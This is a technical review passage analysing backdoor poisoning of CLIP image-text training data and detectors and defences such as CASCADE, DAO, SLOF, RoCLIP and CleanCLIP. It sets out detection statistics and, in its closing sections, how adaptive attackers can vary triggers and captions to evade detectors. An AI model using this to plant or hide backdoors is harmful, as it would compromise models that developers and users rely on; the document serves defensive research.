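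Several targets could make this worse. If an attacker plants banana and aeroplane captions but the pairs with the largest gaps, which supply the references, are all banana pairs, no reference will resemble the aeroplane captions. Poisoned captions still ranked well when Chen and colleagues tested two and three targets at once, with average AUROCs of 0.996 and 0.990, but the paper does not show how the references were divided among the targets.

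Chen and colleagues cite the purity of the reference set as support for the exchangeability assumption. But a set can consist entirely of poisoned pairs and still not represent the other poisoned pairs.

Impurity has a different effect. Bashari and colleagues found, on nine datasets, that references of the wrong kind usually make a conformal test cautious, so that its error rate falls below the chosen limit. In CASCADE's terms, suppose the reference set contains $n_0$ poisoned and $n_1$ clean captions. Let $F$ be the expected share of those clean captions that score no higher than the cut-off, the score a doubtful caption has to exceed to pass. Their result becomes

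$$
\Pr(p\le\epsilon \mid \text{the pair is poisoned}) \;\le\; \epsilon-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\epsilon-F)
$$

For the warp attack, 92 of the 100 references were poisoned. The eight clean captions should have the eight highest scores when the other captions are all about bananas. If they do, four of them score no higher than the cut-off at $\epsilon = 0.05$, so $F = 0.5$ and the limit on missed poison drops from 5% to about 1.1%.

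The defender loses some clean pairs as a result. A doubtful clean caption passes only if at most four of the eight clean references score at least as high as it does. If the references resemble ordinary clean captions, the number scoring that high is equally likely to be anything from zero to eight, so the caption passes in five cases out of nine. CASCADE would flag the other 44% of doubtful clean captions.

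Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.09 would let nearly all clean captions pass and still miss only about 1% of the poisoned ones. But the defender would have to know that eight of the references were clean. Chen and colleagues do not give the $\epsilon$ they used in their experiments.

Bashari and colleagues show that simply deleting the most unusual references can also remove genuine members of the reference group and push the error rate above its limit. They instead have people check up to about 50 of the most suspicious references and remove only those of the wrong kind. CASCADE's reference set has only 100 pairs, so a person could check them all.

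### A dataset with little or no poison

CASCADE always picks 100 references, even if the dataset contains no poison. In a clean CC3M, these references might well include the placeholder pictures left by broken links. The captions of those pictures cover all kinds of subjects, much like a random sample from the dataset.

If the references are ordinary clean captions, the doubtful clean captions are exchangeable with them, and the guarantee means that CASCADE accepts at most a share $\epsilon$ of the doubtful ones on average. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, it would flag about 95% of the doubtful pairs in a dataset that nobody had attacked. The real figure could differ, because even in clean data the 100 worst mismatches are not a random sample. Chen and colleagues did not test a dataset without poison, and CASCADE does not check whether the reference captions share a subject.

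The lowest poisoning rate Chen and colleagues tested was 0.3%. They say their standard rate of 0.5% follows Bansal and colleagues, but Bansal and colleagues poisoned 1,500 images in CC3M, which is only about 0.05% of the dataset.

The reference set should be less pure at lower poisoning rates. For the patch attack at 0.5%, the 400 pairs with the largest gaps included about 363 poisoned and 37 clean ones. At 0.01%, there would be a fiftieth as many poisoned pairs and about as many clean ones, so the same gap cutoff should select about 7 poisoned and 37 clean pairs, and only about a sixth of the references would be poisoned. This estimate should be reasonable because the gaps come from a pretrained encoder and do not depend on the poisoning rate.

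Chen and colleagues also deliberately built impure reference sets. With 50 references, 80% of them clean, the AUROC was about 0.92 on the patch attack and 0.88 on BadCLIP. With 400 references and the same impurity, it was 0.99 and 0.92. So a reference set of mostly clean pairs can still rank poisoned captions fairly well. But AUROC measures only the ranking, not how many clean pairs a fixed $\epsilon$ would flag.

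### Results at a poisoning rate of 0.5%

On CC3M, Chen and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.9867 over nine attacks. A cut-off that catches every poisoned pair flags 5.79% of the clean pairs on average, or about 190,000. In the table, Trojan uses a trigger optimised to activate chosen parts of a network, ISSBA gives every image its own faint trigger, and mmPoison is the trigger-free attack that the relevance filter was designed for.

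| Attack | Poisoned share of the references | AUROC | Clean pairs flagged at full recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 96.6% | 0.9999 | 3.54% |
| Blend | 95.0% | 0.9999 | 3.20% |
| Trojan | 98.0% | 0.9999 | 4.05% |
| ISSBA | 96.6% | 0.9999 | 3.71% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 92.0% | 0.9999 | 3.63% |
| Periodic pattern (SIG) | 97.0% | 0.9999 | 3.22% |
| mmPoison | 97.2% | 0.9999 | 3.77% |
| Label-consistent | not reported | 0.9453 | 11.51% |
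| BadCLIP | 96.5% | 0.9358 | 15.44% |

A detector can have both an AUROC of 0.9999 and a false positive rate above 3%. On average, a poisoned pair ranks behind about 330 clean pairs (0.01%), but the hardest one to find ranks behind more than 100,000.

The figures at full recall fit the conformal test less well. Under the theorem's assumptions, about one poisoned pair in 101 scores higher than every reference and gets the smallest possible p-value. Catching these pairs, about 160 of the 16,500, by p-value would mean flagging every doubtful pair. Avoiding this would require the most unusual poisoned caption to be among the 100 references, which has a probability of about 0.6%. Either the reported rates come from a different score, such as $A(v)$ itself, or the references do not meet the theorem's assumptions. Chen and colleagues do not specify which score they used to rank the whole dataset.

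Label-consistent attacks are clean-label attacks, so their captions fit the images and stage one has little mismatch to detect. Stage two can at best pick out captions about bananas, but unpoisoned banana captions look the same. CASCADE presumably needed a reference set with many banana captions to reach an AUROC of 0.9453, and it is unclear how stage one would have found them. The purity figures leave out this attack. The paper also does not explain how it reached a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which on all of CC3M would require about 16,500 captions that already name the target.

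BadCLIP reduces the mismatch by changing the image instead of the caption. CASCADE's AUROC for BadCLIP was 0.936 with "banana" as the target and 0.993 with "volcano", a larger difference than one would expect. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CASCADE is insensitive to the choice of target. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the AUROC for BadCLIP was also 0.993.

For the other attacks, more poison made detection slightly harder. At a poisoning rate of 10%, AUROCs across eight attacks ranged from 0.968 to 0.981. On three smaller collections, Flickr-PASCAL, MSCOCO and Visual Genome, they ranged from 0.955 to 0.992. Chen and colleagues attribute the slightly lower values on Flickr-PASCAL partly to its captions matching their images poorly. This is surprising, because people wrote those captions to describe the images. Also, the AUROC for most attacks was 0.9999 on CC3M, where many captions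 describe very little.

Most of these attacks create captions by inserting the target's name into templates, which favours a detector that looks for similar captions. In adaptive tests that varied the captions and optimised the trigger, average AUROC fell to between 0.94 and 0.96.

### Checking the comparison with other detectors

Chen and colleagues conclude that CASCADE outperforms the earlier detectors. The closest of these is DAO, which has an average AUROC of 0.9294 and flags 7.85% of clean pairs at full recall. DAO flags fewer clean pairs than CASCADE on the patch attack and BadCLIP, but more on the other seven attacks.

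As noted earlier, DAO's AUROCs for the patch and blend attacks are below the minimum implied by its false positive rates at full recall. CASCADE's own entries have no such conflict, though they could still be wrong.

The entries for SafeCLIP and the loss ranking from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* have a separate problem. Huang and colleagues had published false positive rates for both methods at a true positive rate of 95%, also with ResNet-50. The table compares four of the attacks that both studies tested.

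| Attack | Loss ranking, Chen and colleagues (100% TPR) | Loss ranking, Huang and colleagues (95% TPR) | SafeCLIP, Chen and colleagues (100% TPR) | SafeCLIP, Huang and colleagues (95% TPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.48% | 99.48% | 52.62% | 52.62% |
| Blend | 90.01% | 90.01% | 74.06% | 74.06% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 89.78% | 89.78% | 46.54% | 46.54% |
| Periodic pattern (SIG) | 92.60% | 92.01% | 49.23% | 49.23% |

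Seven of the eight values are identical to the last digit, although the measures and the poisoning rates differ. Both studies also tested a clean-label attack, but those values differ, at 69.94% and 87.06% for the loss ranking and 67.50% and 98.03% for SafeCLIP. If the matching values belong to a true positive rate of 95%, the table compares CASCADE at full recall with other methods at 95% recall, which favours the other methods.

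In another table, Chen and colleagues report that SafeCLIP's true positive rates at a poisoning rate of 0.6% are 83.42% on the patch attack, 57.01% on the blend attack and 85.82% on the warp attack. Huang and colleagues had published the same three numbers as SafeCLIP's AUROCs, at poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.1%.

Some of CASCADE's own results also coincide. Its AUROCs on the patch attack and mmPoison are the same to four decimal places at all five poisoning rates from 2% to 10%. In a test with other encoders, clean accuracy with ViT-B/16 was exactly 4.00 percentage points higher than with ViT-B/32 on five of seven attacks.

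The comparison therefore does not establish that CASCADE is more accurate than DAO. The four DAO values that match Huang and colleagues' ViT-B/16 results lower DAO's average considerably. Huang and colleagues' ResNet-50 results for the same attacks were between 0.9969 and 0.9988. Substituting them would raise DAO's average from 0.929 to 0.960 and leave DAO at most 0.003 behind CASCADE on these four attacks. This would not be a fair comparison either, because Huang and colleagues trained their models from scratch and used less poison, but it shows how much of CASCADE's lead depends on the four doubtful values.

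CASCADE's advantage over plain CLIPScore is easier to believe, because those entries are consistent and CLIPScore flags about eight times as many clean pairs as CASCADE at full recall. A second signal from the captions should help when poisoned pairs make up a large part of the reference set and have similar captions. Measuring the improvement, or comparing CASCADE with DAO, would require running the detectors on the same datasets, including some with 0.01% of pairs poisoned and some with none.

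## What false positives cost and what filtering achieves

Most of the pairs that a detector flags are likely to be clean, because poisoned pairs are so rare. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really are poisoned. It depends on the poisoning rate $p$ as well as on the true and false positive rates:

$$
\text{precision} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}
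$$

The patch attack with ResNet-50 is among the easiest to detect. Huang and colleagues found that SLOF flags 0.25% of the clean pairs when it catches 95% of the poisoned ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a dataset of 2.3 million pairs contains 230 poisoned ones, so SLOF would flag 218 of them along with about 5,750 clean pairs. Only 3.7% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned, even though the AUROC is 99.86%.

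A flag is still informative. The prior odds that a pair is poisoned are about 1 to 10,000. A flag multiplies these odds by TPR/FPR, which is 380 here, raising them to about 1 to 26. For the clean-label attack, TPR/FPR is only 8.5.

The table lists the false positive rates that Huang and colleagues measured at a true positive rate of 95%, and the precision those rates imply for 2.3 million pairs.

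| Encoder and attack | Poisoned pairs | FPR, SLOF | Precision, SLOF | FPR, k-distance | Precision, k-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, patch | 230 | 0.25% | 3.7% | 0.32% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-50, blend | 2,300 | 0.03% | 76% | 0.03% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, three triggers, several targets | 2,300 | 4.36% | 2.1% | 5.85% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, clean-label patch | 1,610 | 11.23% | 0.6% | 12.75% | 0.5% |
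| ViT-B/16, patch | 2,300 | 22.91% | 0.4% | 6.23% | 1.5% |
| ViT-B/16, blend | 2,300 | 62.72% | 0.2% | 0.07% | 58% |

To catch 95% of the clean-label poisoned pairs, SLOF also flags about 258,000 clean pairs. For patches with ViT-B/16, it flags about 526,000 clean pairs, in a test with ten times as much poison as the ResNet-50 patch test. If that false positive rate held at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, precision would drop to 0.04%.

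With ViT-B/16, the number of false positives depends heavily on the choice of score. On the blend attack, k-distance flags about 1,600 clean pairs and SLOF about 1.4 million. To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 model and then training any other encoder on what remains. This is sensible, since all ten attacks worked on ResNet-50 and were detectable in its embeddings. But their retraining experiments used ResNet-50 for both steps, so they did not test whether the method benefits a vision transformer.

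How much a false positive matters depends on what the defender does with flagged pairs. At five seconds per image, a person could review 6,000 pairs in about eight hours, but 260,000 would take about 360 hours. Reviewing a sample may be enough. A random 200 of the pairs flagged in the patch attack would include about seven with the same checkerboard and a caption about bananas, enough to reveal the attack. A sample would help less with a subtle warp, which a reviewer could easily overlook.

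The alternative is to delete everything flagged. Losing 0.25% of the clean data is usually harmless, but losing 11% or 23% might not be.

### Choosing a cut-off without knowing the poisoning rate

Researchers can find the cut-off that catches 95% of the poison because they planted the poison themselves, but a defender has to choose a cut-off without knowing which pairs are poisoned. In theory, a DAO score above 1 marks an outlier. But ordinary images score close to 1, many of them slightly above, so a cut-off of 1 would flag a large part of any collection.

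One of the two practical rules that Huang and colleagues suggest is to flag every pair whose score is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average. If the scores were normally distributed, a cut-off of three standard deviations would flag 0.13% of the pairs, or about 3,000. But outlier scores tend to have a long upper tail, and if they aren't normally distributed, the share can be as high as 10%. A few extreme scores also raise the standard deviation and therefore the cut-off, which can let poisoned pairs through. DAO is especially prone to this because its exponent can make individual scores very large.

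Under the other rule, the defender removes a fixed share of the data, starting with the highest-scoring pairs, so the loss is known in advance. Removing 10% of 2.3 million pairs discards 230,000, whether 2,300, 230 or none of them are poisoned. The rule works as long as the poison ranks near the top and makes up less of the data than the share removed.

When Huang and colleagues varied the share of pairs removed, 1% was enough to stop the patch attack, and between 5% and 10% was enough for the other triggers. They advise defenders to adjust the share until they are satisfied with both security and performance. However, a defender who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, not attack success, and so cannot tell whether removing fewer pairs would still have stopped the attack.

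A third rule, CASCADE's conformal test, is designed to limit the share of poisoned pairs it misses rather than the amount of data it removes, so the defender does not know in advance how many clean pairs it will remove.

### How many missed pairs are too many

A filter with a TPR of 95% can still miss enough poisoned pairs for an attack to succeed. Bansal and colleagues trained models on CC3M with 75, 300 and 1,500 patch-poisoned pairs and measured attack success rates of 95.3%, 98.1% and 99.9%. If an attacker plants 2,300 such pairs and a filter catches 95% of them, 115 remain, more than the 75 that sufficed in this experiment.

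The number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs varies with the training settings. Carlini and Terzis reached only about 50% success with 300 poisoned images, but their targeted attacks succeeded 40% of the time with three pairs. A filter would have to catch more than 99% of 230 such pairs to leave fewer than three.

Of the two usual measures, the FPR at 95% TPR understates how much clean data a defender must discard to stop a strong attack. The FPR at 100% TPR can overstate it, because the result depends on the single best-hidden poisoned pair, which may do no harm alone. A more direct test is to remove the flagged pairs, train a new model on the rest and check whether the attack still works.

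### Retraining on the filtered data

For nine of their attacks with ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Each column in the table shows values before and after filtering. The linear-probe column is an average over seven datasets and excludes targeted poisoning.

| Attack | Attack success | Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet | Linear-probe accuracy |
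|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% → 0.0% | 17.0% → 16.2% | 57.9% → 57.7% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% → 0.0% | 17.1% → 16.7% | 57.4% → 57.6% |
| Filter (Nashville) | 78.7% → 9.6% | 16.7% → 16.1% | 57.5% → 57.5% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 83.8% → 0.5% | 16.2% → 16.7% | 57.6% → 57.1% |
| Blend | 75.9% → 0.6% | 16.8% → 15.8% | 57.8% → 57.2% |
| Periodic pattern (SIG) | 67.3% → 0.2% | 16.3% → 16.4% | 57.7% → 56.8% |
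| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% → 0.6% | 16.5% → 16.7% | 57.3% → 54.2% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% → 15.0% | 16.2% → 16.4% | 57.8% → 56.7% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% → 0.0% | 16.8% → 16.3% | – |

The success rates of seven of the nine attacks fell below 1%. The Nashville filter trigger still worked on 9.6% of the test images, and the attack with several targets worked on 15%. Huang and colleagues describe these two rates as "slightly higher", which understates the 15% rate.

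The detection results limit how much poison can have survived filtering. For the filter attack, DAO's AUROC was 99.62%, so a poisoned pair ranked behind 0.38% of the clean pairs on average. Any poisoned pair that survived the cut ranked behind about 10% of the clean pairs. If more than 3.8% of the poisoned pairs had ranked that low, the average would have been above 0.38%, so at most about 90 of the 2,300 survived. These were apparently enough to preserve part of the backdoor.

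The clean-label attack, by contrast, failed completely even though filtering missed some of its poisoned pairs. DAO needed a false positive rate of 11.45% to catch 95% of the 1,610 pairs, so removing 10% of the data must have left more than 80. When a caption already fits its image, the model can match the two with less reliance on the trigger, which may be why the remaining pairs were harmless. The number of missed pairs a defender can tolerate therefore depends on the attack.

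Chance may also explain part of the remaining success. Both three-trigger attacks include the Nashville filter, yet the success rate fell to 0.6% for one and only to 15% for the other. Huang and colleagues report one retrained model per attack, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

### What filtering does to accuracy

After filtering removed a tenth of the data, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 16.6% to 16.4%, averaged over the nine attacks. It rose in four cases and fell in five, never by more than one percentage point. Huang and colleagues conclude that the removal does not significantly affect clean performance, and take this as a sign that CC3M contains considerable noise.

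Zero-shot accuracy is a coarse measure for models this weak. On a car dataset with 196 categories, for example, accuracy was between 1.0% and 1.5% with or without filtering, barely above random guessing.

The linear probe shows the effect of filtering more clearly. The researchers freeze the image encoder and train a linear classifier on its embeddings of labelled images to measure how much useful information the embeddings contain. On ImageNet, linear-probe accuracy fell after filtering in all eight attacks tested. It fell by 0.6 to 1.0 points for the six attacks with a single trigger, 2.6 points for three triggers with one target, and 1.6 points for three triggers with several targets.

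The multi-trigger models also lost more accuracy on some other datasets. With one target, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.4% to 47.1% on Food-101, a set of food photographs. With several targets, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 75.3% to 68.9%. Huang and colleagues state that these results are consistent with no effect on performance, which is hard to reconcile with losses of six or seven points. It is unclear why filtering would reduce accuracy more when there are several triggers, since the amount of poison and the share of data removed were the same as for most other attacks. An unlucky training run may explain the difference.

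The experiments also don't compare filtering with removing a random 10% of the data. Losing data lowers accuracy somewhat and losing bad captions should raise it, but the results show only the combined effect. Overall averages also don't show whether filtering removes unusual but legitimate subjects. Filtering by outlier score is more likely to discard the only pictures of a rare object than another picture of a living room, and a model could become worse at recognising rare objects without much change in its average accuracy.

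Filtering might reduce accuracy more in better models. Chen and colleagues report that, in fine-tuned models, filtering with DAO lowered average clean accuracy from 58.9% to 56.1% and attack success from 80.4% to 3.7%. CASCADE lowered attack success to 0.12%, with an accuracy of 58.2%. These figures warrant the same caution as the rest of the study, because its success rate for the label-consistent attack without a defense, 83.58%, is identical to the one Bansal and colleagues had published for a model with a third of the accuracy.

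### RoCLIP and SafeCLIP

Some defences try to train safely on the poisoned data instead of cleaning it. Yang and colleagues designed RoCLIP, which weakens the link between an image and its caption without deciding which pairs are bad. RoCLIP keeps a pool of captions, about 2% as large as the dataset, and replaces the oldest ones with captions from recent batches. In every third pass through the data, it pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. Early in training, a street scene with a checkerboard and a caption about bananas will probably get a caption about streets. In the other passes, the model trains on the original pairs. RoCLIP also crops and recolours the images at random and swaps or deletes words in the captions.

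On one million CC3M pairs, RoCLIP reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 78% to 0%. Targeted poisoning worked on 15 of 16 chosen images without RoCLIP and on 2 of 16 with it. The random changes to images and captions account for much of this protection. In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, they reduced backdoor success from 42.3% to 0.33% without the caption pool.

RoCLIP lowers zero-shot accuracy because many images spend a third of their training with a caption that fits them only loosely. In that first study, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 6.6% with RoCLIP and 9.6% without, although linear-probe accuracy rose on most datasets. The drop was larger in the later SafeCLIP paper, where Yang and colleagues measured 5.8% with RoCLIP and 19.4% for ordinary training on all of CC3M. RoCLIP used its pool every second pass in that paper and trained for half as many passes, so part of the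 gap comes from shorter training.

Huang and colleagues tested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP against their own attacks. SafeCLIP uses the ordinary CLIP loss only on pairs that it classifies as safe. They also combined DAO filtering with an extra training objective like SafeCLIP's, which matches altered copies of images with similar images. This makes the comparison fairer, because such objectives improve a CLIP model even without an attack. The table shows the remaining success rates for eight attacks.

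| Attack | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | DAO filter | DAO filter and extra objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean-label patch | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Filter (Nashville) | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Blend | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Three triggers, one target | 2.0% | 32.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% | 0.2% |
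| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Filtering did better than SafeCLIP and RoCLIP on most attacks, and filtering with the extra objective stopped every attack, including the two that persisted after filtering alone. The combination also had the highest accuracy, at 17.4% to 17.9%, compared with 16.7% to 17.6% for SafeCLIP and 12.2% to 15.2% for RoCLIP. Because the extra objective was applied to the same filtered data, its effect on those two attacks suggests that a filter does not have to catch every poisoned pair if the training that follows makes the remaining ones harder to learn.

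Huang and colleagues found RoCLIP and SafeCLIP much less effective than Yang and colleagues did in the SafeCLIP paper. Blend attacks on CC3M succeeded more than 50% of the time in Huang's tests, compared with 0% against RoCLIP and 0.3% against SafeCLIP in Yang's. The poisoning rate cannot explain the gap, because Yang's was higher, at 0.15%. The captions may matter, since Yang and colleagues took varied captions from the training data, while Huang and colleagues used templates such as "a photo of a banana". Near-identical captions give the model a more consistent signal, which could make the backdoor easier to learn.

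The 100% success rate for targeted poisoning is weaker evidence than it looks because Huang and colleagues chose only one image for this attack, so the rate could only be 0% or 100%. The SafeCLIP paper tested 16 images on CC3M, and none of these attacks succeeded against either method.

### Repairing a model with CleanCLIP

To remove a backdoor from a trained model, Bansal and colleagues' CleanCLIP fine-tunes the model on a smaller set of pairs known to be clean. It does not search the training data for poisoned pairs.

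After ordinary fine-tuning with the usual CLIP loss for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs, the patch attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time. The clean pairs contain no triggers, so they don't contradict what the model learned about the checkerboard. CleanCLIP instead minimises a weighted sum of the CLIP loss and a self-supervised loss, which trains the image encoder to match each image with an altered copy of itself and the text encoder to do the same with captions.

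The self-supervised term makes each encoder rearrange its embeddings independently of the other, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target's captions. Without the CLIP term, it also damages the links the model needs. Fine-tuning on the self-supervised term alone reduced the patch attack's success rate to 0.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 19.1% to 13.1%. With equal weights on both terms, clean accuracy was 18.1% and the patch attack's success rate was 10.5%. With the same settings, the success rate was 9.8% for the blend attack, 0.1% for the warp attack and 11.1% for the label-consistent attack.

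Visible patches were the hardest triggers to remove by fine-tuning. With only 10,000 clean pairs, the patch attack still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the blend attack and 0.2% for the warp attack. Patches are among the easier triggers to find in the data, so filtering and fine-tuning partly complement each other.

The source of the clean pairs also matters. The 100,000 pairs in the main experiment came from CC3M itself. When Bansal and colleagues instead used pairs from MSCOCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions, 29% of the patch attacks still worked and average accuracy fell from 18.9% to 15.1%.

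Bansal and colleagues also tested CleanCLIP on a stronger model, OpenAI's original ResNet-50, which had been trained on 400 million pairs. They fine-tuned it on 500,000 pairs, including 1,500 poisoned ones, and the attack then succeeded 94.6% of the time. Applying CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs lowered the success rate to 17% but also reduced accuracy by 1.4 points.

For a developer who needs only one classifier, fine-tuning the image encoder on labelled pictures is simpler. Fine-tuning on 50,000 ImageNet pictures reduced the attacks' success rates to between 0% and 0.17%, with an accuracy of about 41%. The resulting model classifies only ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the developer can no longer define new ones with captions.

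Filtering requires the original training data, while CleanCLIP could work on a downloaded model but requires clean pairs. A random sample of the suspect data would not be clean, because 100,000 pairs drawn from CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs would include about 50 poisoned ones. A defender could instead use the pairs with the lowest suspicion scores, but neither study tested combining the two methods this way.

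### Computing time

Scoring CC3M with k-distance, SLOF or DAO takes about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. On the same hardware, the loss ranking from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* took 4.1 hours and Cognitive Distillation took 11.2 hours.

These times exclude training the model that supplies the embeddings. Huang and colleagues needed about 100 GPU-hours to train each one and about 100 more to retrain on the filtered data. The whole defence therefore takes about 200 GPU-hours, twice as much as ordinary training, and scoring accounts for half a percent of that. For CC12M, training the embedding model alone took 400 GPU-hours. If compute grew in proportion to the data, a collection of 400 million pairs would need about 13,000 GPU-hours to train an embedding model that the defender then discards, and fewer than 200 for scoring.

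The other defences avoid this first model. In the SafeCLIP paper's measurements, a pass with RoCLIP takes 6% longer than an ordinary one. SafeCLIP's repeated sorting of the pairs adds about 10% to each pass, and its warm-up takes about as long as six ordinary passes. CASCADE scores the data with existing encoders. CleanCLIP processes about one million pairs, counting repeats, compared with 192 million in the original training.

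The extra model is easier to justify when several teams will use the data. A publisher could score a dataset once and release the scores with it, so that later users don't have to repeat the work. A developer who trains only one model on the data does all of that work for a precaution that may turn out to have been unnecessary.

### What the detector flags in data nobody attacked

Defenders will usually be filtering collections that contain no planted poison. Huang and colleagues found the placeholder pictures and the repeated birthday cake mentioned earlier among the images with the highest DAO scores in CC3M as downloaded.

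Pairs with a placeholder count as false positives in the precision figures, although removing them can only help a model. Low precision therefore overstates the harm from filtering. Huang and colleagues do not report what share of the flagged pairs had placeholders, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

The 798 near-identical cake pictures make up about 0.03% of the data, more than three times as many pairs as the patch attack needed. Huang and colleagues suspected that models had accidentally learned the cake as a backdoor.

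### Testing the birthday cake

To check this, they tried to recover a trigger from trained models. The method adapts *Neural Cleanse*, an earlier technique for classifiers. It searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that make any image match a chosen caption. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel and determines how much of the pattern covers the original image $x$:

$$
x' = m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x
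$$

With $f$ for the image encoder and $v$ for the embedding of the caption, the search minimises

$$
-\cos\big(f(x'),v\big)+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1+\beta\big(\mathrm{TV}(m)+\mathrm{TV}(\Delta)\big)
$$

The first term draws the altered images towards the caption, the second keeps the mask small, and the third keeps mask and pattern smooth. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, which must be a slip, since minimising it would push the images away from the caption.)

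Huang and colleagues ran 250 steps of this search with the cake's caption as the goal, then pasted the recovered pattern onto ImageNet test images. ImageNet has no category for this cake, so they added its caption as an extra one, according to their project page. Their own CC3M model assigned 92.38% of the altered images to the cake caption, and OpenCLIP's released ResNet-50 model, trained on CC12M, assigned 98.92%.

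Such a search can also succeed without any backdoor, because small, carefully chosen changes can mislead most image models. As a control, Huang and colleagues repeated the search with the caption "a photo of great white shark". Two attempts reached only 45.37% and 13.09%, and the researchers took the gap as strong evidence that the cake was a real backdoor.

The comparison between the shark and cake searches is imperfect because the shark searches started with random values for the pattern, while the cake search started with one of the cake pictures. The mask started at 1 everywhere, so the first "altered image" in the cake search was the cake picture itself. Even a model without a backdoor should match that picture to a caption about a birthday cake. The search then had to shrink the mask while keeping that match, which is much easier than building a shark from noise. If the final pattern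 still shows a recognisable cake, a high success rate may reflect ordinary recognition of cakes rather than a backdoor.

The two goals also differ in that the cake caption was an extra category that contained no test images and exactly described the starting picture, while the shark was one of ImageNet's own 1,000 categories. A fairer control would start from a shark photograph. An even better one would run the cake search on a model trained without the 798 pairs. If success stayed above 90%, the repeated pictures could not be the cause.

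A model trained on CC3M processes the same picture and caption 798 times in every pass, so it could easily learn to link them closely. It remains unproven whether a fragment of the cake then overrides the rest of an image, as a planted trigger does. The evidence is weaker still for the OpenCLIP model, because it was trained on CC12M and the count comes from CC3M.

The answer makes little difference to someone cleaning a dataset, since hundreds of copies of one picture add almost nothing to a model and are worth removing either way. It matters more for the claim that web data already contains working backdoors, because this one example is most of the evidence for it.

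## Poisoning designed to escape detection

Most attackers in the experiments so far did nothing to hide from a detector. A real attacker can read the same papers as the defender and change the poison to evade detection. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the detector an adaptive attack.

Most people who could poison web data control only the data. They choose the pictures, the trigger and sometimes the captions, but the defender runs the training. They can still download a public CLIP model and check how suspicious their pairs look in its embeddings before publishing them.

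An attacker who controls training as well as the data can change the loss to make the poison harder to detect. This attacker is stronger but has less need to evade the detectors described so far, because the victim usually receives only the finished model. For a defender who collects web pairs and trains the encoder in-house, the main threat is an attacker who controls only the data.

### What an attacker gives up

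The detectors rely on three patterns: poisoned images lie far from clean ones, their captions do not match them, and the captions resemble one another. All three result from choices that make the attack easier or more reliable, so removing them usually takes more effort or makes the attack less reliable.

| Regularity | Detectors that rely on it | How an attacker can weaken it | What the attacker gives up |
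|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | k-distance, SLOF, DAO | Use a trigger that dominates the image less, or plant enough pairs to fill one another's neighbourhoods | A reliable trigger, or a cheap attack (SLOF with k = 16 failed only at a poisoning rate of 10%) |
| Mismatch | CLIPScore, SafeCLIP, CASCADE's first stage | Use images that fit the captions, or a trigger that resembles the target | Free choice of images (the clean-label patch needed seven times as many pairs), or a simple trigger |
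| Similar captions | CASCADE's second stage | Vary the captions | A consistent signal for the model to learn |

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) illustrates the trade-off between hiding a trigger and making it strong. Its defence filters image classifiers' training data using a CLIP model and a model trained on the suspect images. In one adaptive test, at a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker randomly varied the strength of a periodic pattern used as the trigger. Many poisoned images escaped the filter, but their triggers were faint, and the filter caught most of the images with a strong trigger.

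Removing the mismatch between poisoned images and their captions may also make the poison ineffective. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) describes a defence that gives images new captions according to how well the two match. An adaptive attack that reduced the mismatch succeeded 0% of the time against this defence on both MSCOCO and Visual Genome. This figure alone doesn't show that the defence stopped the attack, because the modified poison might also fail against an undefended model.

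### A precedent from image classifiers

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* and many later detectors for supervised classifiers rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a model's representation.

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) constructed counterexamples to the assumption that poisoned and clean examples separate in a model's representation. Their attacker controlled only the data. Some triggered images kept their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer determined the label and the model was less likely to let it outweigh the rest of the image. The attacker also used different forms of the trigger in training and at test time, which made the poisoned examples more varied. As a result, poisoned and clean examples overlapped in the representation,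 and the attacks evaded detectors that depended on their separation.

The second change also makes the periodic-pattern test less reassuring. Images with a faint trigger may look harmless, but a model trained on them can still respond to a stronger version of the trigger later.

These were classifiers with fixed labels, so the result may not carry over to CLIP. An equivalent attack on CLIP would include triggered street scenes with accurate captions. This should make the trigger a less reliable predictor of "banana" and leave triggered images closer to other street scenes, which would lower their outlier scores. It would also require extra pairs and might weaken the backdoor. The classifier result shows that all known attacks can share a pattern simply because nobody has yet tried to remove it.

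### A SLOF penalty during training

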